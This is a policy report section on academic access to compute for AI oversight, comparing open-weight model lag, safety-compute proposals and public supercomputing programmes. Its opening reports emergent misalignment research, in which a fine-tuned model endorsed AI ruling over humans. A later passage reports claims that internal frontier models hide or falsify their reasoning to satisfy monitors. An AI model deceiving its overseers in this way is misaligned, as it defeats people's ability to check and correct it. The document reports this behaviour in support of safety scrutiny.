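Emergent misalignment is a case where they did carry over. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them to the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave none. Training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the code alone could not explain the effect, and the apparent intention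 behind the code seemed to matter.

The team included researchers from University College London, the University of Toronto and Warsaw University of Technology. But the study's first and last authors worked at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, so it is only partly an example of university research. The compute was cheap, because OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o at the time, and a run on 3 million tokens would have cost about $75. The team also found a weaker effect in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

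In a follow-up published in June 2025, OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice and found it in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. They also compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found patterns associated with a "misaligned persona" that they could strengthen or weaken to change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. Outsiders had discovered the problem on a small budget, but only the company could examine GPT-4o's internal activity to explain it. Other researchers, some of them at Imperial College London, soon produced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, which a student could study on one GPU.

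The choice of model still mattered, because GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, showed almost no misalignment with the original code examples. A group that tested only that model to save money would probably have missed the discovery. The experiment also depended on OpenAI selling a fine-tuning service for GPT-4o.

A result can change when researchers test larger models. In 2022, academic and non-profit researchers ran a public contest to find tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that larger language models do worse on them than smaller ones. They identified eleven, using models with up to 280 billion parameters. Google researchers then tried the same tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times as much training compute. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved with size.

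One likely explanation is that a model of middling ability has learned an easier task that interferes with the intended one. Suppose a question contains the word "not". A weak model answers at random. A better one can answer questions on the subject but fails to account for the "not", so it scores below chance. A still better one accounts for the word and answers correctly. Someone who tested only the first two would wrongly predict that scores keep falling as models improve.

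Although the contest had used models of several sizes, the trend did not continue for most tasks. Academics are less likely to wrongly assume that a trend will continue if they find out why the behaviour occurs, since the cause may suggest where the trend will end. They can also repeat simple question tests on each new commercial model at little cost.

### The delay from studying open-weight models

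Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in a visual test based on furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately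 or by accident, so the private benchmarks probably measure the lag more accurately.

Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern in October, when it revised its index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The best open model's deficit grew from 3 points to 12, although the firm also changed the subjects it tested. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Moonshot published the model's weights on 5 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scores 65, the same month.

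The lag adds to the time that research takes. If an open model arrives 4.4 months after its closed equivalent and a group needs six months to study it and write a paper, the findings appear more than ten months late. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. In 10.4 months it would grow by a factor of

2^(10.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 3.7

So the paper would describe a model that can handle tasks about a quarter as long as those the newest closed models can.

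Such a delay may not matter for a finding about how transformers store facts, but it matters much more for a warning about a dangerous ability. An open model that catches up with a closed model on a benchmark may also have been trained differently, and may never share the closed model's particular faults. But people use open-weight models too, so academics who examine them are checking real products as well as stand-ins for closed models.

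### Models that companies have not released

Universities cannot test a model that its developer keeps to itself, however large their budgets. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Her sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the models' existence is not in doubt, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

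The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. An academic with a public account cannot check this. Tests of released models can show a company's minimum level of ability, but not how much more capable its best system is. The lag estimates have the same limitation, because they compare open models with the best public closed ones.

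This limit may become more important because staff at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some people Mills interviewed see this as a solution, in which outsiders would benefit through specialised products for science or business. Academics could then test the products but not the model behind them. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument for letting independent evaluators examine models before release. This might use very little of a university's own compute.

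### Reserving frontier compute for safety research

Outsiders who want to run their own experiments on large-scale reinforcement learning or pre-training need chips as well as permission. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a legal minimum for the share of compute that frontier developers use for safety research, perhaps starting at 5% and rising to 25%. A company could meet the requirement by doing the research itself and publishing it, or by donating the compute to outside AI safety non-profits. A university laboratory might count as such a non-profit under a broad reading.

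Even a small share would be enormous by academic standards. Using Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025,

5% × 1,743,000 ≈ 87,000 H100-equivalents

which is about eight times everything at the University of Texas at Austin. If OpenAI gave a tenth of that to outsiders, they would have 8,700 H100-equivalents, enough for reinforcement learning experiments that no university group can now attempt.

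A regulator would have trouble telling safety research from work that makes models more capable, since the same experiment can do both. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the reserved compute to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Academics could use the published code and results even if they received no chips. But if companies had to publish too much, they might avoid using their real production code in the experiments, which would make the findings less relevant to their models. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and outside auditors would decide disputed cases.

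Extra compute for safety research has to come from some other use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, the work of making models stronger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and also delays when the chips used for that research can switch to serving customers. Which choice does less harm depends on how much customers would gain from those chips.

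Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Because this share is so large, a given cut in capability research causes less delay, and Gan finds that taking compute for safety from capability research gives up less than taking it from customers. In the main scenario, extra safety compute taken from customers and used mostly early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan stresses that such figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The model includes only one developer, so it cannot compare safety research inside the company with the same research at a university.

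IFP, an American think tank, proposes waiting until automated AI research passes a defined danger threshold, and then rewarding companies for moving resources into safety research or wider use of existing models.

Voluntary promises may not last. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible in less than a year. A legal minimum would be harder to abandon. But if each company chose which outsiders received its compute, critics could still lose their share as easily as they can lose cloud credits. Having an independent body select the projects would reduce this risk, as long as the companies could not veto its choices.

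## Can publicly funded computing narrow the gap?

Universities could attempt larger experiments if they had access to larger shared computers. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum recommended that governments fund a computing cloud for all academics. They calculated that developing one language-processing model, which Strubell had worked on, took the equivalent of about 58 GPUs running for 172 days, including failed experiments. Buying the hardware would have cost $145,000 plus electricity, about half the price of renting GPUs from a cloud company, and other projects could have used it afterwards.

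### How a shared public computer works

Typically, a government buys the chips and a university or national laboratory runs them. Researchers usually pay nothing, so the operator has to ration the machine. They apply for a number of GPU-hours, and successful applicants log in remotely and submit jobs to a queue. Software starts each job when enough chips are free. ACCESS, the NSF programme that shares out time on American research computers, decides small requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

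The UK government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026), gives the size of the awards on its AI Research Resource (AIRR). The Gateway route, for first-time users and early tests, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. The Innovator route, which last closed to applications in January 2026, offered between 50,000 and 150,000 over six months. Dividing by the hours in each period gives the number of GPUs a project could run without a break:

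Gateway: 10,000 ÷ 2,190 ≈ 4.6 GPUs

Innovator, at most: 150,000 ÷ 4,380 ≈ 34 GPUs

A Gateway award therefore provides about as many chips as a typical academic already has, though probably faster ones. Only the Innovator route lets most groups do work they could not do at their own universities.

Shared machines also need staff to help people use them. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* reports that AI researchers make surprisingly little use of such machines and often prefer to buy weaker hardware that then sits partly idle. It suggests several reasons, including that chip makers' training material is written for people who have a machine to themselves and full control of it, and that researchers used to working interactively dislike waiting in a queue. This evidence is anecdotal, but American funders have met a similar need. UC San Diego's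 *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes an NSF grant that pays specialists to help researchers set up and monitor their work on Nvidia's cloud.

### The US National AI Research Resource

In 2020, Congress ordered a plan for a national AI computing resource. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data, software and training. The government would invest $750 million every two years in resources with a six-year life, so that part of the equipment was always new. Researchers would pay only for use above a basic free amount.

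The full plan would have been large by academic standards, but $2.25 billion over six years is $375 million a year, about 4% of the $9 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on research compute in 2025.

NSF launched a much smaller pilot in January 2024 that combines time on government machines with contributions from companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners. These counts don't show how much computing each project received, and a class that used a few hours of cloud time could count the same as a team that trained a model.

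In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single national portal, coordinate the suppliers of computing and data, and train users. It is tempting to set the $35 million against the original $2.25 billion, but they pay for different things. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the award cannot fund research or buy infrastructure. The closer comparison is with the $55–65 million a year that the task force wanted for day-to-day management. The new centre gets

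$35 million ÷ 5 = $7 million a year

or about an eighth of that. The $2.25 billion has no counterpart in the award at all. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* pointed out, when NSF invited bids in 2025, that Congress had yet to authorise a full-scale NAIRR. The hardware must come from other budgets, such as the one that pays for Horizon in Texas, or from companies.

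NSF's funding rate has fallen from 26% to 19%, so a researcher may also win computing time but not the money to pay a student to use it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also describes a widening gap among universities. In the latest year of the Taulbee Survey, research spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, but hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles.

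Free computing does not by itself correct this. From 2014 to 2023, leading research universities (those in the "R1" category, with the most research activity) supplied about 71% of the users of national computing resources and took roughly three quarters of the time. These shares imply that each R1 user consumed only about a fifth more than other users did:

(75 ÷ 71) ÷ (25 ÷ 29) ≈ 1.2

So the concentration comes mostly from who applies, and less from bigger awards to applicants from rich universities. This is partly expected, since R1 universities employ many of the people who need a supercomputer. But it suggests that a fairer review of applications would change little unless more people at other universities had the time and support to apply. The data also predate the NAIRR pilot, whose record may differ.

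### The UK AI Research Resource

The British programme is easier to assess because it has two known machines and an official evaluation. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge had 1,024 Intel GPUs. Kanishka Narayan, a science minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that neither count had changed since the service launched in July 2025. Cambridge has since replaced Dawn with a machine called Zenith. According to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026), the government paid £36 million for a sixfold increase in the centre's computing power.

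The government published the evaluation, by the consultancy London Economics, in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 British universities ran 414 projects on Isambard-AI and Dawn. The consultants called the speed of construction "remarkable" for a government project. Capacity met demand in the period they studied, but they warned that it was starting to look tight. One reason is that Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, now gives start-ups time on the machines. Academics may therefore find it harder to get time on them as demand grows.

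The evidence of benefits is weaker than the evidence of use, because some of it is self-reported. Around two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of applying. But people tend to be pleased with a valuable resource they received for free, and the users' answers cannot show what they would have done without it. Comparing users with applicants who narrowly missed an award would be more informative.

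A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimates that national programmes meet only about 15% of British demand for advanced computing. Academics rely on them for just under a third of the advanced computing they use. Technopolis's recruitment of respondents probably favoured existing users of the national machines, so the true shares may be lower.

Public machines also fall behind quickly. On the Top500 list of supercomputers, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the year to November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, but even 20 times the capacity of the two original machines would be about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in the previous two years.

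### New York, Switzerland and the European Union

Other public programmes differ greatly in size and in whom they admit.

| Programme | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AIRR, Isambard-AI and Dawn | 5,448 Nvidia GH200, 1,024 Intel | 6,500 at most | UK researchers, public bodies, start-ups and small firms |
| Empire AI, New York | 96 Nvidia H100 in its first machine, 288 Nvidia Blackwell in its second | 800 | Researchers at member universities and institutes |
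| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 10,800 | Scientists in many fields, including the Swiss AI Initiative |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | European researchers, and start-ups and small firms through an EU AI factory |

New York's state government and private donors fund Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes in the state. It started in 2024 with 96 GPUs, fewer than Harvard's Kempner Institute had. Its main attraction is that members compete for computing time with a handful of institutions instead of the whole country.

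The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, has used much of its time on the Alps supercomputer for a few large projects. AI researchers share the machine's 10,752 chips with researchers in other sciences.

By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that also offer data, training and technical help. They give start-ups and small firms free computing time to develop products, while academics mostly apply through separate scientific calls. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reports that the EU's supercomputing body has chosen Bull, which the French government recently renationalised, to build a new supercomputer, LUMI-AI. The AI factories seem to serve industrial policy more than oversight, and universities may have to compete for chips with start-ups, which can promise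 jobs.

### One public resource compared with one company

A GH200 contains a GPU with the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. The British government itself described Isambard-AI as having 5,444 H100s in *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Dawn's Intel chips are somewhat slower, so counting each of them as one gives an upper limit for the two machines:

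5,448 + 1,024 = 6,472 H100-equivalents

as a share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025: 6,472 ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 0.37%

per university project: 6,472 ÷ 414 ≈ 16

OpenAI used about 270 times as much computing power as the two machines together offered, or 135 times as much counting only the half it devoted to research and development. The figure of 16 chips per project is an average that no project actually had. Projects ran at different times, so each could use more chips while it ran, but companies and public bodies also used some of the machines' time. If the sixfold increase at Cambridge applies to 8-bit speed, the British total is now nearly 12,000, and OpenAI's figure from a year ago is 150 times that.

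Universities could add capacity without buying chips by pooling the computers they already have. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) proposes that universities lend out research computers when they are idle, under agreements that cover electricity and staff time. Klosowski founded a venture in this area, so he has a stake in the idea. Machines spread across many campuses would be poor at training one large model, because training requires constant fast communication between chips. They would be better suited to testing, since each machine can run its share of the questions alone. Klosowski's example is a team testing a model it has already built.

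### Models built in public

Public computing can also support scrutiny indirectly, by producing a model whose training anyone can study. Companies that release a model's weights seldom release its training data. If a model released without its data flatters users, outsiders can measure the flattery but will struggle to find out which stage of training caused it.

Apertus, which the Swiss AI Initiative released in September 2025, is the clearest example of a publicly funded alternative. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than a thousand languages, using up to 4,096 chips on the Alps supercomputer and roughly 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They published the weights, copies of the model from different points in training, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the dataset.

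OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. OLMo 3, from November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters and learned from nearly 6 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about

6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Ai2 releases the training data itself as well as the code, the intermediate copies and the data for post-training.

Apertus and OLMo 3 are far behind the largest commercial models. Grok 4's training run was about 75 times the size of Apertus's and more than 400 times the size of OLMo 3's. Before post-training, Apertus did about as well on general language tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was released 14 months earlier. OLMo 3's reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, a model of the same size released seven months earlier. Better models than these two company models were already available when Apertus and OLMo 3 came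 out, so the public models lagged the frontier by longer than those intervals. Both public models are now at least a year old.

That rules them out as stand-ins for the latest Claude or GPT, but it matters less for research on training. Stanford HAI, in a joint submission with two other Stanford centres, argues that open models improve reproducibility and let researchers examine systems for risks. Researchers can do more when a model's training data and saved copies from training are released along with its weights, as OLMo's are. A researcher who suspects that a political bias comes from certain news sites can look up those pages in OLMo's data, check when the bias appeared during training, remove the pages and rerun the last stage from a saved copy. If the bias disappears, the pages were probably the cause. Researchers outside a company cannot run this experiment on its closed model.

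A fault in a commercial model may still have another cause, which outside researchers can't rule out because the company's data are secret. A model of 32 billion parameters may also never develop the behaviour that worries people most about larger models.

### Parity or enough for a task

Public programmes cannot give universities as much compute as large technology companies have, and some governments no longer aim for it. In June 2026, UKRI, the main public funder of research in the UK, announced £60 million for two university-led laboratories. One will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will seek ways to train AI without vast central computing power. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) presents this as a recognition that the UK cannot compete with large technology companies on cash and compute.

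A more useful aim is to provide enough computing for specific tasks. The table compares the computing needed for some training experiments with the British awards. Its estimates are based on H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak, except for the OLMo reinforcement learning run and Apertus, whose figures are the developers' own approximations.

| Experiment | GPU-hours | What would cover it |
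|---|---|---|
| Two runs the size of Pythia-1B, for one controlled comparison | 2,700 | A Gateway award |
| Two reruns of the second stage of pre-training for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 (100 billion tokens each) | 5,900 | A Gateway award |
| The extra reinforcement learning that turned OLMo 3 into OLMo 3.1 (224 GPUs for 21 days) | 113,000 | A large Innovator award |
| Pre-training Apertus 70B | 6 million | All of Isambard-AI for about six and a half weeks |
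| A run the size of Grok 4's | 350 million | All of Isambard-AI for more than seven years |

The third row is the most encouraging because a single public award can now cover a serious version of large-scale reinforcement learning, the one kind of experiment on released models that a typical group could not attempt. An outside team could start from the open model and data, change how the training rewards the model, and see whether it cheats more. Frontier companies train bigger models on longer tasks, and one award would not cover a second run for comparison. But to support university research on this stage of training, a funder would need to give perhaps ten groups 300,000 GPU-hours each per year, which is only about 6% of Isambard-AI's annual 48 million.

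For most other kinds of oversight, the same money would achieve more if it were spent on something other than public computing. Academics cannot run closed commercial models on a public supercomputer, so they need money for API fees to test one as an agent, which a public programme offering only GPU-hours would not provide.

### How much goes to scrutiny

Even a large public computing resource does little for oversight if its users work on other things. Neither NSF's announcement nor Salmon's account of the British evaluation gives the share of computing time spent on AI safety or on examining companies' models. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the 414 university projects included many audits or none.

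The available descriptions suggest that scrutiny of AI is a small part of the work done on publicly funded computers. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* highlighted research on heart disease, respiratory illness and air pollution. At Zenith's launch, the University of Cambridge emphasised health and energy. Universities choose attractive examples for anniversaries and launches, so the actual mix of research may be different. However, the NAIRR pilot focused its first call for proposals on safe and trustworthy AI, and its goals still include interpretability and security, alongside faster scientific discovery and a larger workforce.

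When the British government announced Isambard-AI in 2023, it promised priority access for what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Publicly funded computing may therefore support scrutiny by a government body more than by universities. Funders could resolve much of this uncertainty by labelling each award by purpose and publishing the GPU-hours for each purpose. They could also reserve a fixed share of computing time for oversight, which would protect that work as start-ups begin using the machines. The task force wanted NAIRR's managers to control 5–10% of its resources directly, mainly for emergencies, which might include urgent tests of a newly released model.

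### Objections about people and suppliers

Access to a public cluster does not pay for the staff needed to use it. About half of the respondents to the Georgetown survey would have spent extra money on staff first, and the Innovator award comes with no funding, according to Startup Networks, which reposted the call. A group could receive 150,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $450,000 to rent at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, and still be unable to pay a postdoctoral researcher for the six months the award lasts. Funders could fix this by attaching computing time to ordinary grants, as the NAIRR Task Force recommended.

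This objection is stronger against building another large machine than against sharing existing ones fairly. Boudou and McKeon's supercomputer study suggests that a lack of computing does hold some skilled people back.

Critics of corporate influence object that public computing often depends on the same industry. The British government's page *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners. *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford* (Sencicle, 2026) reports that AMD may provide up to £5 million of computing over 18 months to an Oxford laboratory for open AI research. In 2025 NSF and Nvidia together promised Ai2 $152 million for open models, with slightly more than half coming from Nvidia.

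Buying chips and accepting donated services create different risks. Once Bristol owns its GPUs, Nvidia has no say in who uses them or what they publish, though it may charge a high price for the next machine. A company that donates cloud time or model access can decide not to renew it. The NAIRR pilot is more exposed to this risk, since GovExec (2026) names OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies the pilot linked with researchers. An academic could end up auditing OpenAI's models with credits OpenAI donated. NSF could reduce the conflict by reserving some publicly owned machines, and cash for API fees, for projects that examine the donors' products.
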